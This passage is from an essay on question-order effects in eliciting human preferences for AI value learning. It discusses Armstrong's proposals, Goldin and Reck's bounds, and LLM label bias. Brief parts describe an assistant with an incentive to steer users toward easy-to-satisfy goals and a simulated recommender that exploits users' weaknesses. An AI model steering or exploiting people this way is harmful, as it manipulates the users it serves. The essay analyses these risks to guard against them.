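E(*v*) is what the machine expects to achieve under the new goal, and E(*u*) is what it would have expected to achieve if the change had failed. In the coffee example, the subtraction cancels the advantage of ending up with an easy goal, so the assistant gains nothing by putting the loyalty account first. Armstrong points out that such a machine also has no incentive to learn. It would have no reason to pick a misleading order or to make the effort to pick a fair one.

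A machine that knows about order effects can exploit them as well as correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrated this kind of risk with a simple simulation of a recommendation system that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Half of each video's features appeal to the user's preferences and half to irrational weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish 46 per cent and left them better off.

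In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, among the systems that had to learn, the one that started out knowing people's weaknesses did more harm at first than the one that started out knowing their preferences. They conclude that machines should learn values directly, instead of learning biases and using them to infer values. The simulation can't establish this for real systems, because it assumes that exploiting a weakness gives the user no benefit. A value learner also probably can't follow the advice in full, because it can't interpret a verdict without knowing how the question affected that verdict.

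### Short questions and first reactions

Even a machine with no motive to steer people can influence them by accident through its questions. Armstrong's remedy is to keep the questions short. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the observation that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but can bring others to mind when prompted. A *one-step hypothetical* is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that gets someone to consider an issue and form a judgement. The issue can be new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but the prompt can't lead them through a long argument and must be the first such prompt in a given period, perhaps a week. Nobody could ask a real person all of these questions, so the machine would have to estimate the reactions.

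For the coffee buyers, each account would come first in its own imagined week, so the order effect would disappear. Many customers might still agree with both accounts, as people in MacCrimmon and Larsson's experiment agreed with conflicting rules. The essay accepts that answers will contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, and treats the pattern of contradictions as information. Armstrong proposes weighting conflicting preferences and adding them up, so the problem becomes how to choose the weights rather than how to ask the question.

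A reader of the essay objected that a hypothetical might force someone to make up an answer and then stick to it. For example, a person could answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons why the answer must be right. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter, because nobody actually asks the questions. That is a good reply for a machine that can already predict people accurately, but designers who have to collect real answers to build one can't rely on it, since people who were falsely told they had chosen a particular face often chose that face the next time.

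Some people have a *meta-preference*, a preference about their own preferences, in favour of being changed by arguments, such as "if I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it." A machine that took this at face value could keep presenting arguments and claim the person's permission for whatever preferences resulted. Armstrong would count such a conditional wish only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate anyone, could meet its condition. A wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would defeat the purpose of short questions. He adds that it might also undermine itself, since many incompatible theories can sound convincing. Ruth is a small example, since a wish to follow convincing arguments would support both of her verdicts.

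### Longer conversations

Other researchers want machines to make people think harder. If people construct their preferences when someone asks, a quick answer may be a poor guide to what they would want after some thought. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps people work out their opinions in conversation with a language model.

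In their first study, 21 participants decided what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple computer world where characters pick apples from their own or others' orchards. Each participant saw a few varied examples and explained whether the main character was being respectful. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants responded and could revise their explanations. The system next asked about an example it was unsure of. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how that participant would judge new cases.

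These predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50. A similar system without the reflective exchange scored 59 per cent. In a second study, nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The system with the reflective exchange scored 65 per cent and the one without it scored 53, but the size of this advantage is uncertain, with a plausible range from 4 to 27 points. Simple statistical models scored higher in that study, at 79 per cent, though they needed 30 labelled examples from each person and the conversation used six. In the apple world, such models reached only 59 per cent with 30 examples.

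Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the scores measure how well the system predicted opinions that it may have helped to form. In interviews, several participants said that the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect means. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be, but a system that talked people into its own first guess would also predict their labels better afterwards. The researchers could have measured how far participants moved by having them label some cases before the conversation, and could have tested whether they moved towards whatever the model proposed by giving different participants different suggestions. They did neither, and they didn't vary the order of the suggestions. The participants also judged the behaviour of a character or a car, not their own choices.

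A more recent experiment suggests that a conversation with a language model can change people's priorities even when the model avoids taking sides. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is about decisions in which a person's values conflict, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. The model's instructions named no values and told it not to promote any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. After talking to it, people still shifted temporarily towards *personal focus*, a group of values concerned with their own interests and openness to change, and away from values that govern their relations with others. A machine that recorded people's verdicts straight after the conversation could therefore go on acting on priorities they no longer had.

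If a machine had asked Savage a one-step question at the Paris lunch, it would have recorded the Allais pattern, which he came to regard as an error. After a long conversation between Savage and someone who liked to think in numbered tickets, it would have recorded his corrected answers, but the same conversation with Allais might have left his first answers in place. Short questions can therefore preserve a mistake that the person would gladly correct, while long conversations can replace a preference with one that the conversation produced. The person may be unable to tell the difference, since both preferences feel like the result of careful thought. The first error is easier to repair, because a machine that has recorded someone's first reaction can still let them reflect later, but it can't easily recover a first reaction once a conversation has changed it.

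### Choosing each question from the last answer

Long interviews are tiring, so designers often use *active learning*, in which the machine uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question likely to be most informative. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that this normally assumes that preferences are stable and unaffected by the sequence of questions. They used simulated people to test what happens when preferences change during the interview.

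Each simulated person compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, by weighting each feature and adding up the results. At some point in an interview of up to 50 questions, the weights changed. Some simulated people started to rely on a single feature, some began to consider more, and others switched to entirely new weights. The researchers compared two kinds of active learning with asking random questions.

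With five features, the better of the two active methods usually recovered from the change and overtook random questioning within about 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their questions to learn about preferences the person no longer had.

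The simulated people changed once, at a preset moment, whatever the machine had asked them, so the simulation leaves out the cause of an order effect. If the questions themselves cause the change, active learning could do more damage, because each answer determines the next question, which affects the next answer. Two customers with the same opinions could give different first answers by chance, be asked different questions, and end up with different opinions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a machine that expects early answers to be unstable could ignore them or give them less weight. Armstrong's approach would instead trust the first answer most, because nothing the machine said had influenced it yet. Which policy is better depends on whether people discover their preferences during the interview or acquire them from it.

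Real people's answers to such questions vary. In an earlier study that Keswani and colleagues describe, participants compared kidney patients in ten daily sessions, and for some repeated pairs they departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found that their answers were less stable when some features favoured one patient and some the other, and when people found the decision difficult. People who took longer to answer also tended to be slightly less consistent. These were judgements about strangers, but they suggest a problem for any learner that asks only about the ambiguous choices it can't work out by itself, because people's answers may be least reliable for those choices.

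### When choices and reasons conflict

A machine could also look for people whose choices don't match the reasons they give, and question them first. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tested this idea with a survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Unlike most of the evidence in this section, the survey recorded people's own choices together with their own reasons. The two conflict if, for example, someone gives points to a policy that others support for the sake of the landscape, but mentions only its cost.

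The researchers compared several ways of working out how each participant ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. When choices and reasons conflicted, their preferred methods trusted the reasons, based on the philosophical view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. To check the results, two evaluators read some of the participants' choices and reasons and judged which values mattered more to the participants. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgements more than two and a half times as often as a method that used choices alone.

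The comparison makes the combined method look better than it should, for two reasons. The version that used choices alone ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everybody, because the researchers had marked that value as relevant to all six policies. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, so they would naturally favour a method that relied on them. Even so, they agreed with each other in only 45 per cent of the comparisons they both made. Nobody checked the rankings with the participants. If people can't observe what caused their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, a well-written reason may show which values someone likes to cite rather than which ones influenced their choices. Trusting reasons over choices is another assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be derived from observation.

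Liscio and colleagues then tested whether a machine would learn faster if it started with the people whose choices and reasons conflicted most. It did no better than when it picked people at random. One explanation is that it tended to pick people who had written too little for it to rank their values, so their reasons looked very different from their choices.

The survey was already over before this test, so the researchers simulated participants' answers to the new questions from human readers' labels of their original reasons. Those labels could correct the machine's reading of a sentence but couldn't show whether a participant would change their mind. Real participants who learned that their points and their reasons disagreed might have revised either one, and the outcome could have depended on which the machine mentioned first.

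## How can the questions be designed so that order does less harm?

The two shopping assistants reached opposite conclusions because each showed its customers only one order. Their designers could prevent that by randomizing which account comes first. Finding out what an individual customer thinks is harder, and some ways of trying could change her mind. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from studies of gambles, moral dilemmas and pension plans, so applying it to explanations of people's own choices takes some guesswork.

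### Changing what people see

Counterbalancing takes almost no effort, and both assistants would then report that 55 per cent of customers accept the loyalty explanation. But it corrects the group average without correcting any individual customer's judgement.

Counterbalancing also pulls the average towards 50 per cent, as Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Suppose half of all customers always accept the loyalty explanation, 10 per cent never do, and 40 per cent accept whichever explanation comes first. The average over both orders is 70 per cent, but 83 per cent of the customers with a steady opinion accept the loyalty explanation. Designers who wanted 75 per cent support before acting would wrongly conclude that support among steady customers was too low.

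Showing both accounts on one screen is also easy, and it means people don't have to remember one while reading the other. *Risk aversion and framing effects* reports an experiment in which people made ten choices between pairs of lotteries, either all at once or one after another. They contradicted themselves significantly more often when the choices came one after another. Fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better answers, though, since a full list also makes it easier to answer in a tidy pattern. Contradictions were also rarer when the chances of winning were presented from high to low than from low to high or in random order.

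Position on a screen may matter less than position in time. Benjamin and colleagues turned their decision diagrams upside down for half of the Cornell students. This made a significant difference on only one of 41 screens, and about two would be expected by chance.

Neutral wording is harder because people disagree about what counts as neutral. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox formally define a "transparent" layout for choices about risk and time and give a procedure for constructing one. Their experiment confirmed most of their predictions about how such layouts affect risky choices. A supporter of Allais could still object to any layout that makes certainty less noticeable. The definition also doesn't apply to explanations, which have no probabilities or dates to line up.

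Designers can at least remove some avoidable differences. The habit account makes two claims, that the customer stopped comparing coffees and that the cheaper one would please her just as much. She might reject it because of either claim, and asking about each separately would show which. Phrases that look equivalent also need checking. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe plan a sensible choice. They doubt that this explains their results, but writing "exactly 200" would have removed the ambiguity.

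### More time, the opposite case and a second question

The evidence that extra time for reflection reduces order effects is poor. Extra time changed people's answers to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's moral dilemmas but didn't make those answers depend less on order. A delay of several days might do more, but it also gives people time to forget. In Miller and Campbell's lawsuit experiment, waiting a week before the judgement created an advantage for the side heard first.

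Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people to consider both sides, so a general request to think about the opposite case is probably not enough. A more specific task might work better. In the query theory experiments, the gap between mug owners and non-owners disappeared when people listed their reasons in the order that came naturally to the other group. Similarly, a customer who read the loyalty account first could write down her reasons for accepting the habit account before any for the loyalty account. This might cancel the effect of the reading order or replace it with an effect of the writing order, so the designers would have to test the writing task in both orders too.

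The designers have to ask an individual customer twice, once in each order, to learn whether her verdict depends on order. But her second answer may only reflect a wish to be consistent with the first. Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see two presentations can itself affect what they choose.

The designers can estimate how much people's earlier answers influence their later ones by comparing people who answer twice with people answering for the first time. Suppose 70 per cent of the customers who read the loyalty account first accepted it, and a month later the same customers read the habit account first. If their earlier answers have no influence, about 40 per cent should now accept the loyalty account, as among new customers who read the habit account first. If 60 per cent accept it, many are probably repeating their earlier answers, and the designers would overestimate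 how many have a firm opinion. Another group should read the accounts in the same order both times, to show how often people change their answers even when the order doesn't change.

A second session costs money and loses some participants. Benjamin and colleagues paid students $40.25 per session, and 237 of the 275 they invited back returned. A shopping assistant could question customers twice for less money, but those who answered both times might be the ones with the strongest opinions.

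### Trusting only choices that hold in every condition

Once designers have answers from both orders, they need a rule for interpreting them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that option *x* is better for a person than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

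To apply the rule, economists must separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but don't matter to someone judging the result. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If a planner chooses a red or green car for someone, the colour is the same whoever picks it, so it is part of the option. The order in which the person saw the cars is an ancillary condition, because it is part only of the act of choosing. When an assistant buys coffee for a customer, the customer gets the taste and pays the price, but the order of the two accounts doesn't affect what she receives.

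In the chocolate example, the woman bids €50 for the milk bar after hearing the number 60, and €30 after hearing 0. If no number would move her bid outside that range, the rule implies that the bar is better for her than €25 and worse than €55, but it can't rank the bar against €40. The range of amounts that the rule can't rank against the bar shrinks as the number affects her bid less.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*. It also never rejects an option that the person would choose from the same set under some accepted condition, and no other rule with that property can rank more options. This caution means the rule gives no guidance about Ruth, who stands by her answers in one order and regrets them in the other.

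They allow economists to discard choices made under confusion or manipulation, as long as the economists justify doing so. That would help if one order were clearly misleading, but neither order of Savage's and Allais's arguments is obviously clearer than the other. Bernheim later wrote, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer agreed with all his earlier positions. In a later version of his framework, as Benjamin and colleagues describe it, economists defer to choices made in conditions that help people process information well. This version has the same problem when both orders present the same information equally clearly.

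### What 70 and 40 per cent can reveal

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires each person's choices under several conditions, but most records contain only one answer per person. Goldin and Reck show how to learn something about a group from such records. Their method relies on four assumptions, which for the coffee buyers are:

- the order of the accounts doesn't change what customers want;
- chance decides which order each customer sees;
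- customers who would give the same verdict in both orders are right about what they want;
- order never pushes anyone towards the account shown second.

Now consider a customer who reads the habit account first but accepts the loyalty account. Order can't have pushed her towards loyalty, so she would accept it in either order. These customers make up 40 per cent of those who read the habit account first. By the same reasoning, the 30 per cent who reject the loyalty account even when it comes first would always reject it. The remaining 30 per cent accept whichever account comes first. Since chance decided who saw which order, these percentages apply to all customers, and the share of order-consistent respondents who accept the loyalty account is

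0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57.

In an example from Goldin and Reck, 40 per cent of an internet company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. Among the consistent customers, who would make the same choice either way, 53 per cent prefer to share. With 1,000 customers in each group, the margin of error for that estimate is about 3 points.

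The estimate depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which is doubtful for order because experiments have found both primacy and recency. If some customers favour the last account they read, the method wrongly counts them as people with firm opinions, half on each side. The true share among order-consistent respondents could then be anywhere from 57 to 100 per cent. It is 62.5 per cent in the mixed population described earlier, and 100 per cent in the population mostly led by order, because the few customers there with a firm opinion are all loyal.

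Even if the fourth assumption holds, the 57 per cent does not establish what the customers who follow the order prefer. The share of all customers who prefer the familiar brand could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the customers who follow the order really prefers it, to 70 per cent, if all of them do. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 10 and 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone who thinks the customers who follow the order have no preference to discover can stop at the estimate for the others.

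It is tempting to assume that the order-led customers would divide in the same way as the rest, but they may differ in relevant respects. People who care little about coffee might follow the order because a mistake would cost them little. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics. Suppose half of the customers drink coffee daily and half only occasionally:

| Customers | Accept loyalty account when first | Accept it when second | Order-consistent | Share of those who accept it |
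|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily drinkers | 80% | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Occasional drinkers | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 70% | 57% |

If customers whose answers depend on order have the same preferences as the consistent customers in their row, 78 per cent of daily drinkers and 20 per cent of occasional drinkers prefer the familiar brand. The average is 49 per cent. The original estimate showed a majority because it gave less weight to occasional drinkers, fewer of whom answered consistently.

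Another approach is to change how easily order sways people, without changing what they want. Suppose that 70 per cent of customers accept the loyalty explanation in one order and 40 per cent in the other, and that giving them more time changes these figures to 65 and 50 per cent. The share who accept it whatever the order has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, and the share who reject it whatever the order has risen from 30 to 35 per cent. Two thirds of the customers whom the extra time made consistent therefore favour loyalty. This gives some evidence about what the order-led group prefers, but it assumes that the extra time revealed their preferences instead of creating them, which defenders of constructed preferences deny.

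Goldin and Reck applied their methods to decisions about joining a pension plan by employees, some of whom were enrolled by default. They found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol, so those who would make the same choice under either default did not represent everyone. They still concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees wanted to take part. The employees were making their own choices with real money at stake, but a default also saves effort, unlike the order of two explanations.

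The third assumption can fail too. If some customers accept the loyalty account in both orders because it is more flattering, the method would classify them as loyal despite this bias.

### When the order decides the answer

If someone's answer changes with the order of the options, they might have no preference between them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in language models. They made models choose between two outcomes labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it picked A both times. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Its choice depended on the label only at the middle sum, where it may have valued the money and the car about equally.

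Mazeika and colleagues also fitted numerical values to many such choices and used them to predict further ones. Averaging the answers from the two orders, so that "always A" counted as a 50–50 split, made the predictions markedly better for a wide range of models. They concluded that models forced to choose often express indifference by always picking the same letter.

The result fits both indifference and incomplete preferences. If GPT-4o valued the car at exactly $3,000, it should take $3,100 in either order. If its choice still depended on the label at $3,100 and even at $4,000, the model would have no exact price for the car, just as Sher and McKenzie's mug owner had no exact price for the mug. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities.

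People's order effects probably have other causes as well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants could express neutrality by choosing the midpoint of the rating scale, but order affected their ratings anyway. They were judging imaginary emergencies, and people might well be more indifferent about coffee. The designers could test this by adding the answer "I don't mind which" and offering small discounts. If a discount of a few cents settled a customer's choice in both orders, she was close to indifferent.

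Recording a customer as indifferent when she is conflicted could harm her. A customer who doesn't mind loses nothing if the assistant buys the cheaper coffee, but Ruth might care a great deal about both certainty and money without knowing how to weigh them. The assistant could instead keep both explanations open and compare what each mistake would cost. Suppose that switching brands would save a habitual buyer €2 a month but leave a loyal buyer €6 a month worse off overall. For a customer it hasn't questioned, the assistant should keep the familiar brand if the chance that she is loyal is above 25 per cent (2 ÷ 8). Under Goldin and Reck's four assumptions that chance is between 40 and 70 per cent, so the assistant can keep the familiar brand without knowing what the order-led customers want. If a loyal buyer would lose only €2, the threshold would be 50 per cent, which falls within that range,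 so the evidence would not settle the choice.

Acting cautiously makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse. For coffee, the assistant could keep sending the customer's usual brand and add a small sample of the cheaper one. But if it never changed anything without a firm verdict, it would preserve the habits that the designers wanted to question. Asking again later is most useful if the customer will have learned something in the meantime. Tasting both coffees without labels would help her judge whether she likes the cheaper one just as much, whereas after a month of waiting she might only have forgotten why she hesitated.

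### Language models as stand-in respondents

A language model could answer the same question in both orders without tiring, and without remembering its first answer if each question starts a new conversation. This makes models attractive substitutes for human respondents, especially for proposals like Armstrong's one-step questions, which require a machine to predict people's reactions.

Mazeika and colleagues used such substitutes to simulate a citizens' assembly. They gave the model Llama 3.3 profiles based on US census data, including age, occupation and income, and randomly assigned each profile to one of the two main parties. Six simulated citizens voted on each question, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match the votes. They then compared the smaller model's answers to new questions with those of the simulated majority. This tested how well one model copied another, so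 it could not show whether either model's answers matched how Americans would vote.

Models have order effects of their own. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favoured A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A designer who used GPT-4o as a stand-in for undecided customers might therefore report a primacy effect, while one who used Claude might report a recency effect. Averaging over both orders removes the model's bias, but it would also remove any human order effect that the model had reproduced.

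A model with more stable answers would not be a better substitute for human respondents. People's answers can change with the wording, so a very stable model could miss the presentation effects that the designers want to find. GPT-4o's rankings of outcomes, for example, stayed much the same across seven languages and several phrasings of the question. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew. A newer model that showed none could be even less like a customer whose answers depend on the order. Models may still help designers spot confusing wording before they question real people.

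### Training people to answer as the machine expects

Designers could try to make people's answers fit the assumptions used to train a machine, rather than changing those assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains machines on people's judgements of their behaviour.) The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone this scoring, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

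A person can compare two stretches of behaviour by the points collected or by the quality of the decisions. A vehicle that picks up a coin while heading the wrong way may collect more points than one driving straight to its destination that hasn't arrived yet. If a machine is trained on the assumption that people count points, it will learn the wrong lesson from someone who judges decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to steer people towards one basis or the other, and compared them with a control group.

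| What the researchers changed | Intended basis | Did answers shift as intended? | Did the machine learn the scoring better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figures | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the relevant figures | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people in the same game | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in a different game | Points | Yes | Yes |
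| Trained people in a different game | Decisions | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Decisions | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the figures and training people in the same game had clear effects. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning another game tired people out. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The last column shows that answers closer to the machine's assumptions don't guarantee better learning.

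Rewording the question was the easiest change to make, but its effects were the least predictable. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards counting points. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as its points. Instead, the wording significantly shifted answers towards judging the decisions.

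Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. That is plausible in a game where everyone has just learned the scoring and the researchers could check what the machine had learned against the correct answer. Nobody has a correct answer for the coffee buyers, who may also answer differently if they know that a machine is learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed that a system would learn from their answers sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. A customer might likewise say that the cheaper coffee is fine because she thinks thrift is a good example to set.

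Training improves measurement when it helps people understand which question they are answering, but it biases their answers when it favours one reply. Customers could learn to distinguish "Did habit influence this purchase?" from "Do you stand by it?" without being steered towards a particular answer. To check for bias, designers could try a new procedure on people whose preferences they already know fairly well, such as some who have repeatedly paid extra for the familiar brand after tasting both coffees, and others who have happily switched. A good procedure should make the two groups easier to tell apart. If it moves both groups towards the same answer, it is influencing what they say.

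The Cornell students provide a less direct check. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that random error in the students' choices fell by 70 per cent over the two sessions, and they found no sign of a systematic change in average willingness to take risks. Better measurement should produce this result. But the estimates of the average were imprecise, and the calculation assumed that the students' real preferences obeyed expected utility theory. Designers who build the same assumption into a value learner could train people to read every gamble as a table of numbered tickets until the Allais pattern disappeared from their answers. The machine's model would then fit Ruth's answers very well, even if she still hated the thought of losing a guaranteed million.
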